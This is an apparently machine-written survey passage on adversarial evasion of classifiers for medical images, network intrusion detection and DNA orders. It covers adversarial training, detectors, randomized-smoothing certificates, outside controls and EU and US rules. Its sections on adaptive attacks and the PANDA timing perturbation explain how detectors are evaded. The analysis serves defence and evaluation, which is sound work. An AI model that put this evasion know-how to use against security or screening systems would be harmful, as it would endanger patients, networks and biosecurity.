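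Axelsson suspected that operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false, but he had to rely on research from power stations and factories. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested the effect on 51 people, recruited mostly through university computing courses and mailing lists. Each judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

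The second group took about 40% longer, and a median of 33% of its escalated alarms were real, compared with 80% in the first group. The paper presents this as a fall in analysts' performance, but the lower proportion of real alarms given to the second group would alone produce most of it. The first group caught about 83% of the real alarms and wrongly escalated about 21% of the false ones. At those rates, analysts given 7 real alarms and 43 false ones would escalate about 6 real and 9 false, so only 39% of their escalations would be right. Both groups judged about three-quarters of all alarms correctly.

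The second group caught a smaller share of real alarms on average (69% against 78%). The difference was not statistically significant, though a larger study might have confirmed one. An experiment lasting under an hour also can't measure exhaustion that builds up over months. According to a figure cited by Casoria and colleagues, 70% of analysts with less than five years' experience leave within three years, but people leave jobs for many reasons besides false alarms.

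### How late a missed intrusion comes to light

At the supercomputing centre, staff detected 66% of the successful attacks on the day they happened, but the investigations took 53 days on average. In one case from November 2021, an intruder got into a database server at 3:42 a.m. and downloaded files to it two minutes later. The intruder then used the server to attack other machines, which set off more than 1,000 alerts. Six weeks later, staff were still examining a copy of the server.

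*CORTEX* (2025), a paper on using AI agents to sort alerts, cites a much higher IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. The two figures cover different stages and organisations. Both leave out intrusions that were never discovered, so they understate how long a successful evasion could last.

According to Casoria and colleagues, the security company CrowdStrike found that intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to others. Even a correct alert may therefore come too late if it sits in a queue for hours.

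### When repeated attempts help the attacker

An attack that rarely works can become dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and failures have no consequences, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each failure had a 10% chance of ending the campaign, the chance of success within 20 attempts would fall to 33%, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to 34%.

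How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts also depends on whether the attempts succeed or fail independently. A 5% success rate may mean that one malicious file in 20 always evades the detector and the other 19 never do. Resubmitting one of those 19 would then achieve nothing, and small variations on it may fail for the same reason.

The 64% figure is most realistic for someone who tests varied malware against a private copy of an antivirus program, because they lose only time when an attempt fails. It can also apply to criminals who attack many unconnected companies, if an alert at one company doesn't reach the others.

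Apruzzese and colleagues criticise studies that assume an attacker can make any number of attempts without anyone noticing. That assumption is a poor fit for an intruder inside a single network. Since 2020, the supercomputing centre has automatically blocked some of the internet addresses that set off alerts. An intruder with many addresses could keep trying, but would use them up and might attract attention.

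A doctor who resubmits a refused insurance claim with a new version of the same image leaves a record of both versions. A refused DNA order reveals the customer's interest in that sequence, but this deters further attempts only if the supplier keeps a record of the order and other suppliers can see the record.

Repetition can also help the defender, because an intrusion usually involves more than one connection. If each of ten malicious flows had an independent 50% chance of evading the detector, there would be only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that all ten would evade it. Someone would still have to find a real alert among 10,000 false ones.

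### One success rate, different risks

A simple estimate of risk multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

The table uses invented figures to show how attacks with the same success rate can carry different risks.

| Attack | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images in insurance claims | 200 | 50% | $5,000 | $500,000 |
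| Evasive intrusion at a large company | 4 | 50% | $2 million | $4 million |
| Hazardous DNA order | 1 in 1,000 years | 50% | $10 billion | $5 million |

The last two rows have similar totals, but the estimate for DNA is much less reliable because nobody knows how often such an order would occur. Assuming one every 100,000 years would reduce the expected harm to $50,000, whereas raising the success rate from 50% to 90% wouldn't even double the expected harm. Averaging also treats one catastrophe like many small losses, even though a company can recover from a bad year in a way that the victims of a fatal outbreak can't.

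The chance of success in this formula is for the whole attempt, so a laboratory success rate can't replace it. Suppose a method evades a detector 90% of the time, but only one intruder in ten can get the feedback the method needs, and only half of the altered attacks still do damage. The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4.5%.

Some attackers would also succeed without fooling the classifier. Yang and colleagues compared 11 successful attacks with the alert records and found four that network alerts could not have detected. An adversarial example would not have helped those four intruders get past the network monitor, so an estimate of the damage that evasion adds should exclude the damage they did.

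## Defences in the three fields

Some defences change the classifier so that small changes to an input no longer alter its output. Others check for altered inputs or make inputs harder to alter. Most have drawbacks that affect patients, customers or security staff even when nobody attacks.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for those that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

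min_θ E [ max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

E is the average over the training examples, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change δ. For each example, the inner part finds the δ that raises the loss J the most. The outer part then adjusts θ to lower that loss. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with PGD. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

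Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined adversarial training with training on images whose contrast had been changed, as it might be by different equipment. One term of their loss penalises wrong labels on attacked images, and the other penalises differences between the model's outputs for the clean, contrast-shifted and attacked versions of the same image. They compared the combined method with adversarial training alone and several other methods, using 20-step PGD as the test attack. They report accuracy mainly as curves, so the figures below are approximate.

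| Images | Effect on clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, three classes | No loss from either method | Adversarial training alone did 3 to 5 points better under stronger attacks |
| Mammograms, two classes | No loss from the combined method | The combined method did best up to a budget of 8, then fell below 40% |
| Lung ultrasound, three classes | Some loss from both methods | The combined method stayed above 70%, but never beat adversarial training alone |

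Models that received only adversarial training still predicted less reliable probabilities when contrast changed. A hospital that considers new scanners more likely than attacks might therefore prefer the combined method, even where it is slightly weaker under attack.

The mammogram classifier seemed robust even without any special training, since its accuracy stayed above 50% until the budget reached 5. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high-resolution images are harder to attack, but the way they measure the budget may explain the result better. If they limited the L2 distance, as their description suggests, and pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 5 across 1,024 by 1,024 pixels allows a typical change of 0.005 per pixel, or about one grey level. Ma and colleagues' classifiers also failed at one grey level. On one of the smaller X-rays, the same budget would allow a typical change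 of nearly six grey levels.

The ultrasound accuracy may be too high because nearly identical frames could have appeared in both the training and test sets. The data consists of 3,119 frames from 195 videos, and the paper does not state whether the researchers kept all frames from each video in the same set.

All the figures for performance under attack come from PGD, which also produced the training examples. GenoArmory's defences worked against one attack and failed against another, which shows why testing with a second type of attack is better. Mouton and colleagues used the stronger AutoAttack. Their hardened pneumonia classifier was right 73.9% of the time under this attack, compared with 83.7% on clean X-rays.

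Adversarial training can reduce accuracy far more on everyday photographs than it did on these X-rays. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares hardened and ordinary models on standard benchmarks. On ImageNet, with a budget of four grey levels, the hardened models correctly label 50% to 84% of clean images and 26% to 64% of attacked ones, while the ordinary reference model correctly labels 93.58% of clean images. Differences in design explain some of the gap in clean accuracy, but a substantial gap remains between hardened and ordinary models of the same design.

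### Why a pixel budget doesn't fit DNA or traffic

If a change within the budget can alter the true label, adversarial training teaches the model to make mistakes. Suppose a developer trains a classifier of harmful mutations to resist any one-letter change. One such change to the beta-globin gene causes sickle-cell disease, and the training would teach the model to classify the mutated gene as harmless.

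Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar example from malware detection. Some classifiers examine the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as a request to write to a file. An attacker could replace that request with one to read a file or one to write to the system's settings. Neither replacement is obviously the smaller change, because the first alters the action and the second alters its target.

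Traffic features also differ too much to share a single limit on perturbation size. A developer can instead generate training examples from changes that an intruder could make, such as extra connections or delayed packets, and recompute every feature from the altered traffic. This protects the model only against the kinds of change the developer thought of. For DNA, the closest equivalent would be to train on variants that laboratories have already tested, but few sequences have such variants.

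### Detecting altered inputs

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspected adversarial inputs and leave the classifier unchanged. Others clean every input, for example by smoothing it. Dong and colleagues warn that cleaning is riskier for medical images than for photographs, because the signs of disease may occupy only a few pixels.

Ma and colleagues' near-perfect detectors of attacked scans have a recent counterpart in network security. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) aim to protect a system based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on benign traffic rebuilds unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error suggests an intrusion.

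The PANDA attack turns 235 packets into a square black-and-white image. Each row is one packet, and each column is one bit of its timing, addresses, port numbers or length. PANDA then applies FGSM only to the 32 columns that record the time between packets.

Bunzel and Siwakoti's main detector calculates

S = error in the timing columns / error in all columns

and flags the traffic if S is 0.160 or more. On unaltered traffic from internet-connected cameras, S averaged about 0.04, and the attack raised it to about 0.32. Their other detector trains a small autoencoder on the timing bits alone. The table counts windows of 235 packets.

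| Detector | Altered windows caught | Unaltered windows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of error in timing | 38,947 of 39,058 | 2 of 39,058 |
| Timing autoencoder | 1,323 of 1,342 | 1 of 1,342 |

On one brand of smart light bulb, the main detector caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans, which look for programs running on a device. Both figures are below its overall detection rate.

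A larger problem is that the altered traffic in the main test could not exist as real packets, because the attack changed bits by up to 0.5 and a bit can only be 0 or 1. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as real packets and read it back, the original system's scores returned almost to those for the unaltered attack traffic. They tested the main detector on the in-memory version, where a simple check for fractional bits would probably have worked too. They tested the timing autoencoder on the saved packets, most of which the original system would presumably have caught anyway. Neither test clearly measures protection against real traffic that evades the original system.

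### Attackers who know about the detector

Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker doesn't know about their detectors. An adaptive attack drops that assumption. If D(x) is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker can search for a change that maximises

J(θ, x + δ, y) − c · D(x + δ),

where c sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. The result should fool the classifier and look normal to the detector at the same time.

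In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten of the published detection methods they examined, mostly by changing the attack's loss function. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Many of these defences had passed tests that their inventors called adaptive, but those tests often reused a standard attack with small adjustments. Tramèr and colleagues instead studied how each defence worked and designed an attack for it.

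A high score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence, because those attacks were not designed to avoid the detector. It shows that the detector recognises the traces those particular methods leave. PANDA's trace is an error concentrated in the timing columns, and Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who changed other fields might avoid leaving it. The original system makes this harder, since errors in other fields lower S but raise the total error, which the system also monitors. Only an adaptive test could show whether an attacker can pass both checks.

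In *Medical Aegis* (2021), an attack completely bypassed several leading detectors for medical images by making the internal features of altered images resemble those of clean ones. The paper's own detector kept an AUC above 0.90 against most attacks, even when the attacker knew its parameters. This is better evidence than a test with standard attacks, but the detector's designers chose the attacks themselves, as the designers of the 13 defeated defences had. A test by an outside team with a reason to break the detector would be more convincing.

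### What a certificate guarantees

Certified robustness avoids the contest between attacks and defences by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. The main method for large networks is randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the input can shift the share of votes only slightly, so a label with a large majority is safe from small changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the exact relation. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change with an L2 size below

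R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. *Position* (2025) gives a version that also uses the runner-up's share of the votes.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates a lower limit from a sample of votes, with a small chance of error. Even if all 200 noisy copies get the same label, and the permitted chance of error is 1 in 1,000, the software can conclude only that p is at least 0.966, which gives a radius of 0.456. More votes can increase the guaranteed radius but take longer. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this slowness the method's main weakness.

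*Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. A certificate applies to the input the model received and doesn't show whether someone had already altered it. If an attacker has moved a scan well into the "healthy" region, the wrong label can also receive a certificate.

### Certified results for medical images

*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) certified the robustness of three medical vision-language models on six datasets. These models usually perform badly on noisy images, and retraining them for every noise level takes a lot of computation. *PromptSmooth* instead learns a small set of prompts so that a single model can handle several noise levels.

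Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to certify a model's confidence as well as its label. A well-calibrated model that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time, but an attack can open a gap between confidence and accuracy. They grouped images by confidence and calculated an upper limit on this gap for each group. The limit is the sum of the gap on clean images, a margin for sampling error, and their estimate of the most an attack could change the confidence.

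This is weaker than a proof. It uses the gradient of the confidence at the original image to estimate how fast confidence can change, though the gradient may be steeper nearby. The sampling margin allows for a small or unlucky sample, but not for an attack that turns right answers into wrong ones.

In tests on eight datasets, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the groups with the two smaller vision transformers. But it was loose, differing from the measured gap by 0.32 to 0.50 on average. With a limit of 0.4, a model that reports 90% confidence could be right only half the time. The permitted change was also so small that, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by 0.1 would reach the maximum.

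### Certified results for traffic and DNA

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) certified two 8-billion-parameter language models that classify flow records written as text. Li added noise only to the features that an attacker can set directly (14 of the 25 in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset), such as packet sizes and port numbers.

Certified accuracy is the share of test flows that the model labels correctly with a large enough certified radius. In the last column of the table, the radius covers a change of up to 0.05 in every controllable feature at once.

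| Dataset and model | Ordinary training, radius 0.05 | Training with noise, radius 0.05 | Training with noise, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 20.6% | 76.2% | 69.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 14.4% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 33.3% | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 56.7% | 100% | 100% |

Training with noise affected certified accuracy more than the choice of features did. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, the same method gave certified accuracies of only 4% and 10% at a radius of 0.05, but doubling the number of noisy training copies raised them to 76% and 69%. When Li trained models with noise on all features and then certified random sets of features, average certified accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for the features that an attacker controls.

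The certificate covers much less than an intruder can do. It holds only if the other features stay fixed, but sending extra packets also changes totals and rates that Li classes as only indirectly controllable. Turning a TCP flag on or off changes its value by 1, more than twice the largest radius that can be certified with 200 votes at the main noise level. A real attacker can flip a flag, and the certificate doesn't apply to the result. Li instead considers the certificate cautious because no change within the radius can flip a flag.

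The tests used only 120 to 168 flows per dataset, and each certificate took 220 runs of the language model. Certifying every flow on the example network, which has 10 million flows a day, would take 2.2 billion runs a day. XGBoost, which is far faster, reached 53%, 67% and 74% on the three datasets without any training on noise.

*BARS*, an earlier method for traffic classifiers, adapts the noise to very different kinds of features. *CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, comes closer to what attackers do because it addresses padded packets, delays and inserted dummy packets. A guarantee stated in those terms is easier to compare with an intruder's abilities than one stated as a distance between lists of features.

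*RS-Del* (2023) offers a possible approach for DNA. It deletes random parts of a sequence, classifies the shortened copies and takes a vote, then certifies that the winning label would stay the same under a given number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. A brief search found no certified result for a DNA classifier. Such a certificate would also be no help when a small edit should change the label, as the sickle-cell mutation should.

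### Controls outside the model

Measures outside the model can work even if the classifier remains easy to fool, but each is aimed at a particular kind of attacker.

| Measure | Who it stops or slows | Who can still attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner signs each image | An outsider who alters stored or transmitted scans | Someone who controls the scanner or puts a patch on its lens |
| Restricted, logged access to the archive | An outsider without an account | Staff with permission to edit images |
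| Limits on queries | Someone probing a live service | Someone with a private copy or a surrogate |
| Undisclosed features | An intruder who needs to know what the detector measures | An insider, or someone making blind changes |
| Several independent detectors | Someone whose attack fools only one model | Someone whose attack transfers |
| Expert review | Someone using small perturbations on scans that a doctor reads | Someone who removes the visible tumour |

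To sign an image, the scanner computes a hash of the file and encrypts the hash with a secret key. The hospital's software can then check that nobody has changed the file. It has to check before resizing or compressing the image, because those steps also change the file. A signature would expose CT-GAN's forgeries if the scanner signed the scans before the attacker intercepted them. It would also catch a dermatologist who added noise to a signed photograph, but not one who photographed a different patient.

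Signatures don't help with DNA orders because there is no original to compare them with. Identity checks and shared records of refused orders are more useful.

Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both. If 60% of the attacks that evade one also evade the other, 6% get through. Two medical neural networks that start from the same public model may be closer to the second case. Raising an alert whenever either detector flags an input also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags a different 0.1% of benign flows, a computer network with 10 million flows a day gets about 20,000 false alerts instead of 10,000.

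Keeping features secret takes little effort and makes a surrogate harder to build. But it also hinders outside researchers, like those who found the Cylance flaw, who might spot a weakness before a criminal does. A company can reduce this problem by giving selected testers confidential access, much as IBBIS does with its sensitive protein data. Buyers then have to trust the testers, since they can't repeat the tests themselves.

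Frequent retraining, which quickly weakened elShehaby and Matrawy's gradient attacks, also makes an attacker's knowledge go out of date without hiding anything from testers.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty, requiring high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model make mistakes. The article does not specify a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy under attack.

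The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Medical devices were among these products when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

The Act treats the three fields differently. Diagnostic software is usually high-risk if an outside body has to assess it under medical device law. A model developed and used only for scientific research is exempt. This exemption covers many DNA classifiers, but one that interprets patients' mutations in a clinic may count as a medical device. According to the Act's introductory text, components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components, so an ordinary intrusion detector would usually fall outside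 the high-risk rules.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. When makers apply to market such a device, they must give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. They must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

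### What agencies recommend

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance explains how manufacturers can meet those duties. It recommends analysing likely threats, authenticating data and testing the device by trying to break into it. The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may use another method that satisfies the law. A separate January 2025 draft from the agency on AI-enabled devices includes data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider.

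NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification (mathematically proving properties of a neural network) as the defences that have held up best against evasion attacks. It warns that they reduce accuracy or need a lot of computing.

Rules on DNA orders have mostly relied on funding conditions and voluntary guidance. A 2024 framework from the White House science office told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It did not require suppliers to screen orders from anyone else. In May 2025 an executive order directed the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The UK government's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary.
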